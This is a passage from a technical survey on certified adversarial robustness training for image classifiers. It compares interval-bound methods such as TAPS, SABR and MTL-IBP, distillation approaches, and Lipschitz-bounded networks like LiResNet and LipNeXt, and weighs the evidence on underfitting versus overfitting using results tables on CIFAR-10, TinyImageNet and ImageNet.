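IBP's errors multiply from layer to layer, so another option is to stop using it partway through the network. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which splits the network into two parts. IBP passes the input box through the first part and produces a box of possible neuron values. A PGD attack then searches that box for the values that give the highest loss when passed through the second part. The box contains combinations of values that no allowed image could produce, which makes the estimate of the worst-case loss too high. The attack partly offsets this error because it may miss the worst point in the box, which lowers the estimate.

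The first part of the network can learn from this only if the gradient passes back through the attack to the limits of the box. There is no natural formula for how the point returned by the attack depends on those limits, so TAPS uses a substitute rule. If p is the point's position between the lower limit (p = 0) and the upper limit (p = 1), the lower limit receives a share max(0, 1 − 2p) of the gradient and the upper limit a share max(0, 2p − 1). For a point one-tenth of the way from the lower limit to the upper, the lower limit gets 80% of the gradient and the upper limit none.

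TAPS also attacks each wrong class separately. A proof has to rule out every wrong class, and the point with the highest overall loss may be classified correctly even when other points in the box are not. The final training loss is the TAPS loss multiplied by the IBP loss, so the product rule weights the gradient of each by the value of the other. The TAPS estimate therefore has more influence on images with a high IBP loss. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the full one.

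On a small convolutional network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was about one-sixth of IBP's, and TAPS reduced it by another factor of five. Mao and colleagues attributed TAPS's higher accuracy to this precision.

### A weighted sum

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that a much simpler construction works just as well. The loss of their method MTL-IBP is

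(1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP,

where L_PGD is the loss at an attacked image and L_IBP is the loss computed from the interval bounds. At α = 0, this is adversarial training, which gives accurate networks that verifiers can hardly ever certify. At α = 1, it is IBP training, which gives networks that are easy to certify but much less accurate.

A family of losses is called expressive if increasing a single parameter moves the loss continuously from the attack loss to the bound loss without ever decreasing it. SABR is expressive, with λ as the parameter, and so are two relatives of MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP. CC-IBP mixes the between-class score differences from the attack and the bound before computing the loss. Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses, L_PGD^(1−α) · L_IBP^α.

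For example, suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 1 at the attacked image, while IBP can guarantee only that the lead never falls below −3. The cross-entropy losses for these two leads are 0.31 and 3.05. With α = 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.59 for MTL-IBP, 0.44 for CC-IBP and 0.39 for Exp-IBP. If the lead can actually fall as low as −0.2, the true worst-case loss is 0.80, and all three methods underestimate it. But narrowing the network's intervals still lowers all three mixed losses, whereas it does not by itself lower the attack loss.

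In their experiments, De Palma and colleagues found that all three mixtures matched or beat the best earlier results, and that a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss did not necessarily give a better network. This second finding counts against the usual explanation for SABR and TAPS. The CTBENCH results also count against it, since TAPS, the method designed for the most precise estimate, certified fewer CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 than SABR or MTL-IBP. Being able to adjust how strongly the intervals constrain the network seems to matter more than estimating the loss precisely.

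### What the mixture gains at each radius

Mao and colleagues trained all these methods on the same architecture, CNN7, in CTBENCH. These are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images, with the IBP results repeated for comparison:

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
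| TAPS | 74.44 | 62.62 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.69 | 35.25 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 66.09 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.54 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

Replacing IBP with MTL-IBP raises certified accuracy by 8.42 points at 2/255 but by only 0.13 points at 8/255, which is too little to count as a gain. Over three runs at 8/255, certified accuracy averaged 34.99% for IBP and 35.23% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18 points. Clean accuracy does improve by almost 6 points at 8/255. Other datasets show a similar pattern. Certified accuracy rises from 19.82% to 27.73% on TinyImageNet at 1/255, but only from 93.80% to 93.90% on MNIST at 0.3.

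Dividing the test images by outcome shows where the gain at 8/255 is lost:

| Outcome, % of test images | IBP, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, 2/255 | IBP, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 32.51 | 21.18 | 51.49 | 45.72 |
| Wrong only under attack | 11.39 | 11.13 | 13.03 | 18.26 |
| Undecided | 0.11 | 3.28 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Certified | 55.99 | 64.41 | 35.28 | 35.41 |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is about 11 points higher, and most of that improvement carries over to certified accuracy. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is almost 6 points higher, but the share of images whose classification an attack can change also rises by more than 5 points. A better verifier couldn't certify those images, because the network isn't robust on them.

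Adversarial training also improves robustness over IBP much less at the larger radius. The PGD-trained CNN7 beats the IBP-trained one by about 16 points of attacked accuracy at 2/255, but by less than half a point at 8/255, so moving the loss towards PGD is unlikely to add much robustness there. EDAC has higher attacked accuracy than PGD at 8/255, with almost the same clean accuracy. It is designed to make robustness generalise better, so poor generalisation at the adversarial end of the mixture may be part of what limits these methods at 8/255.

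The best settings in CTBENCH differ accordingly. MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss a weight of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. The radius of SABR's small box is 0.1 times the training radius at 2/255 and 0.7 times at 8/255. In TAPS, the attack covers five ReLU layers at 2/255 and one at 8/255. Mao and colleagues based their search on earlier work, so these numbers are not independent evidence. For MTL-IBP, they tried only weights from 0.01 to 0.05 at 2/255 and from 0.4 to 0.6 at 8/255.

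Propagation tightness shows a similar contrast. At 2/255, certified accuracy falls as tightness rises, and the best networks have a tightness close to 0. At 8/255, there is no clear relationship between the two. IBP's constraint on the weights therefore accounts for much of the underfitting at the smaller radius, where relaxing it helps, but some of that constraint seems to be necessary for robustness at the larger one.

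Some of the reported advantage of the newer methods came from poorly tuned baselines. In the original papers, MTL-IBP led IBP by 10.39 points at 2/255 and 0.47 at 8/255. After Mao and colleagues tuned both methods, the lead shrank to 8.42 and 0.13 points.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 can exceed 35%. Müller and colleagues list 40.39% for SortNet, a network whose architecture limits how fast its output can change in the ℓ∞ norm. At 2/255, however, its certified accuracy is only 56.94%, well below that of the mixed methods.

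### Overfitting returns

A weaker bound lets a network fit its training images more closely, including details that don't carry over to new images. Mao and colleagues saw this strong overfitting with published settings and countered it by raising the ℓ1 penalty until training and validation performance roughly matched.

A table in their appendix lists the penalty (in millionths) chosen for each method and setting, along with the weight α of the IBP loss in MTL-IBP.

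| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | PGD | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP | α in MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.02 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.05 |

The penalties were largest by far on TinyImageNet and smallest on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MTL-IBP used a larger penalty than IBP in the three settings where α was small, and in two of them it used the same penalty as PGD training. Where α was 0.5, its penalty was no larger than IBP's. The network seems to need more regularisation the closer the loss is to adversarial training. SABR fits this pattern less well, since its penalty was never much larger than IBP's.

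The penalties are only a rough measure of overfitting. Smaller weights also narrow the intervals, so a penalty can raise certified accuracy even in a network that doesn't overfit. Clean accuracy helps separate the two effects, because we wouldn't expect narrower intervals alone to improve it. For IBP on TinyImageNet, a penalty of 10 millionths raised certified accuracy from 19.04% to 19.82% and clean accuracy from 25.68% to 26.77%. Even plain IBP therefore seems to overfit somewhat there, although about three-quarters of its clean predictions are wrong. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, by contrast, the penalty that gave IBP its best certified accuracy slightly lowered clean accuracy, from 67.81% to 67.49%.

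Early stopping, the most dependable remedy for robust overfitting, is harder to use with these methods. After IBP training, IBP can score every checkpoint with little compute. But IBP certifies less than 1% of the images for the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, so its score is useless for choosing a checkpoint. The full verifier took about 75 hours to certify the test set, compared with 10 hours to train the network. For methods such as MTL-IBP that provide no usable score, Mao and colleagues instead averaged the weights over training.

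### Can a certified loss help adversarial training?

MTL-IBP usually generates its attacked images with a single-step attack, which can cause the sudden collapse called catastrophic overfitting. In CTBENCH, using more attack steps lowered its certified accuracy in most settings. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, investigated whether the interval term prevents the collapse and whether it can improve accuracy under attack when proofs are not the goal.

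The experiments covered MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and a method called ForwAbs. ForwAbs starts with the width of the input box and multiplies it by the absolute values of each layer's weights in turn. It then sums the result over the outputs and adds that sum to the attack loss as a penalty. ForwAbs takes less compute than IBP because it needs one pass through the network instead of two.

The first tests used a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Without an interval term, the network lost nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks about halfway through training at ℓ∞ 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255. Each of the three methods prevented the collapse at both radii. At 8/255, however, Exp-IBP did so only with very strong regularisation, which left the network less robust than the other two methods did.

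De Palma and colleagues next used N-FGSM, a single-step attack that starts from strong random noise and collapses only at larger radii. At 24/255, all three methods prevented the collapse, gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack than five-step PGD training, and took less time. At 12/255, the methods did much worse than N-FGSM alone. They had been tuned for 24/255 and used with the same settings at the smaller radii, so better tuning might reduce the gap.

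The results were best with long training and a shallower network. These are CNN7's accuracies under AutoAttack after 160 epochs, as percentages averaged over five runs. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs use N-FGSM as their attack, and plain IBP uses no attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 8/255 | CIFAR-10 16/255 | CIFAR-10 24/255 | CIFAR-100 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
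| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44 | 20.72 | 14.79 | 3.25 |
| ForwAbs | 37.92 | 17.61 | 14.39 | 4.31 |
| IBP | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |

Exp-IBP beats five-step PGD at all three CIFAR-10 radii, and plain IBP beats ten-step PGD at the two larger ones, though its lead at 16/255 is within the margin of error. Still, random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, so none of these networks is much use at 24/255. At 8/255, the most practical of these radii, ten-step PGD is clearly better.

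The methods fail on harder data. On CIFAR-100, multi-step training outperformed them with every architecture tested. On SVHN at 12/255, N-FGSM did not collapse on its own, but adding MTL-IBP's interval term made it collapse.

De Palma and colleagues attribute the SVHN failure to the depth of the ResNet, whose IBP loss at the start of training is more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower networks. MTL-IBP's weighted sum can't easily balance an attack loss and an IBP loss of such different sizes. If the attack loss is 1, the IBP loss is 10¹⁰ and α is 0.1, MTL-IBP's loss is about 10⁹, and the attack loss hardly affects it. A much smaller α makes the IBP term negligible once the bounds have shrunk. With the same numbers as before, Exp-IBP's loss is only 10.

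Robust overfitting is a separate problem, and preventing catastrophic overfitting is not evidence that an interval term prevents it as well.

### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Adversarially trained networks classify more images correctly than certified ones with the same architecture, so two papers from 2026 use them as teachers. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a term to CC-IBP that keeps the student's features close to the teacher's. The features are the neuron values just before the last layer. The term compares the teacher's features on the clean image with a mixture of the student's features on the attacked image and their IBP limits, using the same α as the main loss. The method is called CC-Dist. These are averages over six runs, in percent:

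| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 79.83 | 81.59 | 63.51 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 54.13 | 55.18 | 34.89 | 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 41.31 | 43.86 | 26.45 | 27.61 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41 | 28.62 | 13.56 | 14.12 |

Certified accuracy improves by about half a point to a point everywhere except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the difference is within the margin of error. Adding a similar term to SABR and MTL-IBP didn't improve certified accuracy at 8/255 either. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at that radius. The student's clean accuracy is also much further below its teacher's at 8/255 (55% against 78%) than at 2/255 (82% against 88%).

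The second method, AD-CERT, comes from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* and transfers predictions instead of features. It replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a penalty for the difference between the student's class probabilities on the attacked image and the teacher's on the clean image. AD-CERT certified 65.08% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. The best earlier results for ReLU networks were 64.60%, 35.52% and 27.88%, all from CC-Dist. These leads of 0.3 to 0.5 points are about as large as the variation between runs in De Palma's experiments.

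The paper also compares the two methods using the same teacher, code and verifier. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% and CC-Dist 59.80%. But CC-Dist had reached more than 64% in De Palma's experiments, and the comparison used settings chosen for AD-CERT. The penalty and the IBP weight were the same as De Palma's, so the teacher is the main known difference between the two CC-Dist results. AD-CERT's lead of more than 5 points may therefore be due more to CC-Dist's sensitivity to its teacher than to AD-CERT being the better method.

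Distillation could be improving either fit or generalisation. With ordinary labels, the attack loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, but with a teacher, the loss is lowest at a finite lead. If the teacher gives cat a probability of 80% and dog 10%, the student's ideal lead of cat over dog is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. The AD-CERT paper suggests that a finite ideal lead makes the loss smoother, which would improve fit by making optimisation easier. Softer targets reduced robust overfitting in Dong and colleagues' adversarial training experiments, which would be a generalisation benefit.

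One of the paper's experiments without an IBP term is consistent with better generalisation. At 2/255, a student trained only to match the teacher's predictions under attack reached 73.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the teacher's 72.41%. At 8/255, however, the student scored 41.64%, slightly below its teacher's 42.48%. Comparing certified accuracy on the training set with and without a teacher would separate the two explanations, but both papers evaluate their networks on held-out images.

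## Are Lipschitz-bounded networks short of capacity?

Lipschitz-bounded networks get their proofs from a cap on how fast the class scores can change, so IBP's interval errors and sign restrictions don't affect them. Researchers still disagree about why their certified accuracy is low. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, argue that these networks underfit because the cap uses up their capacity. They write that a leading design stops improving much after about a dozen blocks of layers, though it still can't overfit even the CIFAR-10 training set. But Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks that fit this training set almost perfectly, with proofs of robustness, and did badly on new images.

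### Layer bounds that multiply

The usual Lipschitz bound for a whole network is the product of its layers' bounds, which can be far above the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer alone has a bound of 2, so the product is 4, and a proof based on it needs four times the margin that the true constant would require.

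Small errors also compound with depth. If each block's bound is 5% too high, the bound for the network is too high by a factor of 1.8 after 12 blocks and 5.8 after 36. The training loss uses this bound, so training has to make the network much flatter than the true worst case requires. Hu, Leino and colleagues hypothesize that this is why stacking more copies of a block adds so little usable capacity.

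Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they only rotate or reflect their input, which preserves its length, so the bound for a stack of them is exactly 1. Residual blocks, which add their input x to the output g(x) of a small subnetwork, are harder to bound. If g can stretch its input by a factor of at most K, the standard bound for the block is 1 + K. The block reaches this bound only if g(x) points in the same direction as x, which is unlikely with thousands of coordinates.

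Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, therefore used a single convolution as g. Each block is then a linear map, whose Lipschitz constant can be estimated closely with little compute, and the nonlinear activations go between the blocks. They call this network LiResNet. The table gives certified test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 for networks with 256 channels.

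| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Conventional residual blocks | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1 | 66.6 |

LiResNet is the only design that improves with depth, but its accuracy levels off at 66.9% between 30 and 36 blocks. Width helps a little more. Going from 64 to 512 channels in a 12-block network raised certified accuracy from 64.6% to 66.9%, but multiplied the weights in each block by 64.

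Hu, Leino and colleagues attribute this plateau to underfitting. But test accuracy would also level off if the network fitted its training images but generalised poorly. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* doesn't report certified accuracy on training images, so it doesn't rule this out.

### Why a proof can need more neurons than a decision

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) describes a need for extra capacity that remains even when the Lipschitz bound is exact. In its two-dimensional example, a point belongs to class A if both its coordinates are negative and to class B otherwise, so the boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. A network with two hidden neurons can compute max(x₁, x₂) and use it as B's lead over A. The lead never changes by more than the distance the input moves, so the network is provably robust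 at radius ε wherever either class leads by at least ε.

With ε = 0.5, the point (0.4, 0.4) is classified robustly, because the nearest point on the boundary is the corner, about 0.57 away. But the lead there is only 0.4, so the proof fails. The points at distance ε from the corner form a quarter circle, while the points where the lead equals ε form another right angle. In the square between the two corners, about 79% of the area is within ε of the boundary, and the other 21% is robust but unproven.

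The problem gets much worse in higher dimensions. If d flat surfaces meet at right angles, the share of the corresponding cube that is truly within ε of the corner is

π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. For d = 10 this is about 0.25%, so almost the whole cube is robust but unproven.

Most Lipschitz-bounded networks are piecewise linear. They often use the MinMax activation, which sorts pairs of neuron values and so preserves lengths. Such a network has to approximate a curve with many short straight segments, and more segments take more neurons. Leino trained networks with 2, 20 and 200 hidden neurons on points placed around the corner at ε = 0.5. The network with 20 did better than the ideal two-neuron solution, but only the one with 200 came close to certifying every point. Certifying nearly all the points therefore took about 100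 times as many neurons as representing the decision boundary. Leino cautions that such a small example is hard to extrapolate to real networks.

The smaller networks learned a blunter corner, which moved the decision boundary. A shortage of capacity for proofs can therefore show up as lower clean accuracy, like ordinary underfitting, as well as in many images that are robust but unproven.

If Leino's argument is right, certification should also generalise poorly. Training encourages a network to round its contours near training images but not elsewhere. The network may therefore classify a test image near an unrounded corner correctly and robustly, yet be unable to certify it. Adding neurons could let the network certify more training images without helping much on new ones.

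Results from Hu, Leino and colleagues limit how much loose proofs can matter on CIFAR-10. Their best network classifies 87.0% of unaltered test images correctly. The other figures depend on the ℓ2 radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 82.3 | 78.1 | 4.2 |
| 72/255 | 76.4 | 66.6 | 9.8 |
| 108/255 | 69.6 | 53.5 | 16.1 |

A perfect verifier could raise this network's certified accuracy by at most 4.2 points at 36/255, but by up to 16.1 points at 108/255. At 36/255, ordinary classification errors account for 13.0 of the 21.9 points of certified error.

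The limitation comes from piecewise linearity, not from Lipschitz proofs in general. Leino proved that if a network's lead always equals the distance to the boundary, the Lipschitz certificate is exact everywhere. He suggests using activations that can produce smooth curves. Brau and colleagues describe a theorem that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. Like the similar theorem for IBP, it doesn't bound how large the network may need to be.

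### What adding layers achieved

Hu, Leino and colleagues tested the capacity explanation by enlarging LiResNet. They started with 12 blocks of 512 channels and added eight dense layers, which connect every neuron to every neuron in the previous layer. They then made the dense weight matrices orthogonal, and finally gave the added layers a residual form, so that each initially passes its input through almost unchanged. The figures are certified test accuracies at ℓ2 36/255, in percent.

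| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| With eight dense layers | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| With orthogonal dense layers | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| With residual orthogonal layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |

The eight layers have 2,048 neurons each, so they add about 34 million weights to a network of about 49 million. Sixteen layers reached only 73.7% on CIFAR-10. Adding layers that mix information between positions in the image changed the result by no more than 0.3 points, so extra weights don't always help.

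Size also can't explain the whole improvement. The last two steps added no weights but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2.2 points, about two-fifths of the total gain. Orthogonal layers have tighter bounds, and the residual form makes a deep stack easier to train, so these steps may have helped the network use the capacity it already had.

A comparison of ways to constrain the dense layers also suggests that the problem is optimisation rather than a lack of capacity. With everything else the same, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 75.4% to 78.1%. Layers with only a Lipschitz penalty improved slowly at first because they had to become nearly orthogonal during training. They overtook two of the constrained types only after roughly 300 to 600 epochs.

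Generated data further complicates the comparison, because both networks trained on it. The 70.0% baseline is LiResNet's result with a million generated images, and without them it reaches 66.9%. The 75.6% network trained on equal numbers of real and generated images in each batch. When Hu, Leino and colleagues trained the enlarged network on real images alone, it reached 69.2%, slightly less than the original LiResNet with generated data.

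| Dataset and training images | LiResNet | Enlarged network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, real only | 66.9 | 69.2 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, real and generated | 70.0 | 75.6 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100, real only | 38.3 | 39.0 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100, real and generated | 41.5 | 46.5 | 5.0 |

These comparisons combine results from two papers, and the later one used a larger maximum radius in training, so the exact gains are uncertain. But on both datasets, the extra layers helped much more when the network had more images to learn from. If LiResNet had been too small for the original training set, enlarging it should have helped substantially with that set alone. The ablation therefore shows that capacity limits a network trained with generated data, but it is much weaker evidence that capacity was the main limit on the 50,000 real images.

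### A 1-Lipschitz network that fits CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training set robustly. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network with eight layers for 3,000 epochs, without data augmentation (random changes to the images such as cropping and flipping). The loss subtracts √2 from the correct class's score. This matches the margin needed to prove robustness at an ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius of 36/255.

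Both networks fitted the training data robustly. The fully connected one had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set even at radius 1. Both did much worse on test images at every radius. Prach and Lampert note that this kind of overfitting seems to need many epochs.

A proof at radius 1 requires the training images themselves to be far enough apart. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance D apart. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the lead of one class over the other can change by at most √2·D between them, so

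margin of the first image + margin of the second image ≤ √2·D.

If both images are certified at radius 1, each margin exceeds √2, so D must be greater than 2. The near-perfect result therefore means that almost all CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are more than 2 apart, and that the network found a function with margins large enough to certify them at radius 1.

In another of their experiments, a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network trained with augmentation and an offset of 1/4 had a certified accuracy at the standard radius of 93% on the CIFAR-10 training set and 62% on the test set. The test error of 38 points consists of 7 points of training error and 31 points of generalisation gap. Overfitted adversarially trained networks show the same pattern, but the IBP-trained networks described earlier do not.

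Augmentation can greatly reduce training certified accuracy. When Prach and Lampert also reduced the images to their 16 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, training certified accuracy was 97% without augmentation and 64% with it. Since the same kind of network reached 97%, the 64% does not by itself show a lack of capacity.

The opposite restriction shows that underfitting doesn't always come from capacity or optimisation. Prach and Lampert removed the first 512 components, leaving only 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached 85% test accuracy, but the 1-Lipschitz network certified only about 9% of its training images. With so little variation left, images of different classes are too close together to certify at a radius of 36/255, however large the network is.

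Prach and Lampert trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with two settings of the same loss to check whether such architectures always generalise badly. One setting gave 93.2% clean test accuracy and no certified accuracy, while the other gave 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. The architecture can therefore generalise well when it doesn't have to be robust. The difficulty is finding a function that is robust on new images too.

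Prach and Lampert conclude from the fitting experiment that their networks have enough capacity for the current number of training images. They do not claim that the networks could fit the whole distribution of images robustly, and they expect bigger networks to help if the training set were a few orders of magnitude larger.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The networks of Hu, Leino and colleagues and those in the fitting experiment trained under very different conditions:

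| | Enlarged LiResNet | Robust fitting experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 800 | 3,000 |
| Augmentation of real images | Crops, flips and random distortions | None |
| Generated images | Half or more of each batch | None |
| Loss | Required radius adapts to each image | Fixed offset of √2 |
| Largest radius required in training | 108/255 | 1, or 255/255 |

Augmentation and generated images make a training set harder to memorise, because the network rarely or never trains on exactly the same picture twice. Fewer epochs also leave less time to memorise it. LiResNet could therefore underfit with its own training recipe even if it has enough capacity to fit the 50,000 original images.

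The loss also matters. Hu, Zou and colleagues designed a loss called EMMA, which Hu, Leino and colleagues also used. For each image and each wrong class, EMMA computes the radius that the network can currently certify and requires that radius, up to the training maximum, instead of the full radius from the start. If the network misclassifies an image, the required radius is zero and EMMA works like ordinary cross-entropy.

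Hu, Zou and colleagues compared EMMA with a loss that always requires the full radius. They found that the fixed loss restricted the network more, so it needed weaker augmentation or a smaller training radius to avoid underfitting. But those changes could cause what they call robust overfitting. They judged this by a wide gap between clean and certified accuracy, which is a less direct sign than a gap between training and test accuracy. Their account still fits well with Prach and Lampert's experiment, which combined a fixed offset with no augmentation and produced severe overfitting.

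So the two findings are compatible if the first is a claim about LiResNet and its training recipe. The broader claim that Lipschitz-bounded networks can't overfit CIFAR-10 is wrong. The direct test would be to train LiResNet for 3,000 epochs without augmentation or generated images and certify its training set. If LiResNet still couldn't fit that set, its architecture would be at fault, but if it could, its underfitting would mostly result from the measures researchers use to improve test accuracy.

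Capacity may still affect test accuracy even when a network can fit the training set. Many 1-Lipschitz functions can fit the same images, and a larger or better-designed network may learn one that generalises better. Prach and Lampert's convolutional network certified 62% of test images, compared with 66.9% for LiResNet trained without generated data. The training recipes differ, so the architecture may account for only part of this difference.

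### Scaling up to billions of weights

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) tested much larger networks. LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by moving them only within the set of orthogonal matrices during training, which takes less computation than converting unconstrained matrices into orthogonal ones at every step. It mixes information from neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some channels by one position instead of using convolutions.

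The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Weights | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, quadrupling the number of weights raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0 points, but lowered certified accuracy by 0.4 points at 72/255 and by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that clean accuracy kept rising as they enlarged the network further, while certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to the small dataset. After they added generated images, going from 256 to 512 million weights improved clean accuracy and certified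 accuracy at all three radii.

They call the decline robust overfitting, although it appears between networks of different sizes, not during a single training run. Another possible explanation is that the larger network gave up wide margins to classify more clean images correctly, which would also lower certified accuracy at large radii. Certified accuracy on the training set would help distinguish the two explanations, but the benefit of generated images is more consistent with overfitting.

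The decline also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 without generated images, the larger network did better at every radius. Certified accuracy rose from 41.3% to 44.1% at 36/255 and from 21.8% to 22.2% at 108/255. On TinyImageNet, the larger network was about 3 to 4 points better at every radius. So the smaller network was short of capacity in most of these settings, even without extra data.

The evidence for a shortage of capacity is strongest on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained networks on 400 of its 1,000 classes and certified them at ℓ2 radius 1. As the width of their 32-layer networks increased from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, certified accuracy rose at every step, from 22.9% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, with no sign of a plateau.

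LipNeXt's gains from depth did level off. With 2,048 channels, certified accuracy was 22.4% at 8 layers, 26.2% at 32, 26.9% at 64 and 26.8% at 128. With the total fixed at a billion weights, 32 layers worked best. Loose layer bounds can't easily explain the plateau, because LipNeXt's orthogonal matrices, shifts and activations all preserve lengths, so adding layers doesn't loosen the overall bound. Very deep networks may be hard to train for other reasons.

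On the full ImageNet dataset, LipNeXt trained without generated images reached 40.3% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 with one billion weights and 41.2% with two billion. At radius 1, it reached 21.1% and 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for a LiResNet with 51 million weights. Doubling the number of weights still helped, but only by about one percentage point.

LipNeXt may also have benefited from a curved operation of the kind that Leino recommends. Its last pooling step computes the ℓ2 norm of each channel's values across the image, a function that isn't piecewise linear. The paper's ablations cover the activations, shifts, padding and optimiser, but not this step, so its contribution is unknown.

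### Spending a limited margin

If margin is scarce, another option is to use it better. Lai and colleagues took this approach in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Their network, BRONet, combines a more computationally efficient orthogonal layer with a loss that spreads margin more evenly across the training images.

Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as an image's margin grows, even after the image is certified at the required radius. An unconstrained network can increase its margins by scaling up all its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't. By the inequality above, extra margin for one image may leave too little for a nearby image of a different class. Brau and colleagues explain that the logit annealing loss weakens the reward for extra margin once an image is comfortably above the target. Training can then use the network's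 capacity for images that are not yet certified.

This is a narrower idea of limited capacity than having too few weights. The inequality depends on the distance between images, so it applies even to an infinitely large network. But Prach and Lampert's result at radius 1 suggests that the distances between CIFAR-10 training images are much larger than proofs at radius 36/255 require. The loss is therefore more likely to help training find a good allocation than to overcome a hard limit. It could also improve generalisation by discouraging very confident fits to individual images.

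The reported gains are small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list 70.6% certified accuracy for BRONet on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 without generated images, and 69.8% for the enlarged LiResNet in a rerun by Lai and colleagues. BRONet is the smaller network, with 68 million weights to LiResNet's 83 million, so its advantage doesn't come from size, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new loss from that of the new layers. With generated images, BRONet's certified accuracy rises to 78.3%, a gain almost ten times its lead over LiResNet.

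## What does more training data do for each kind of training?

More training images of the same kind should help only a little if a network only underfits, and much more if it overfits. Adding data is therefore a way to test which problem a network has, and researchers have tried it with both certified and adversarial training.

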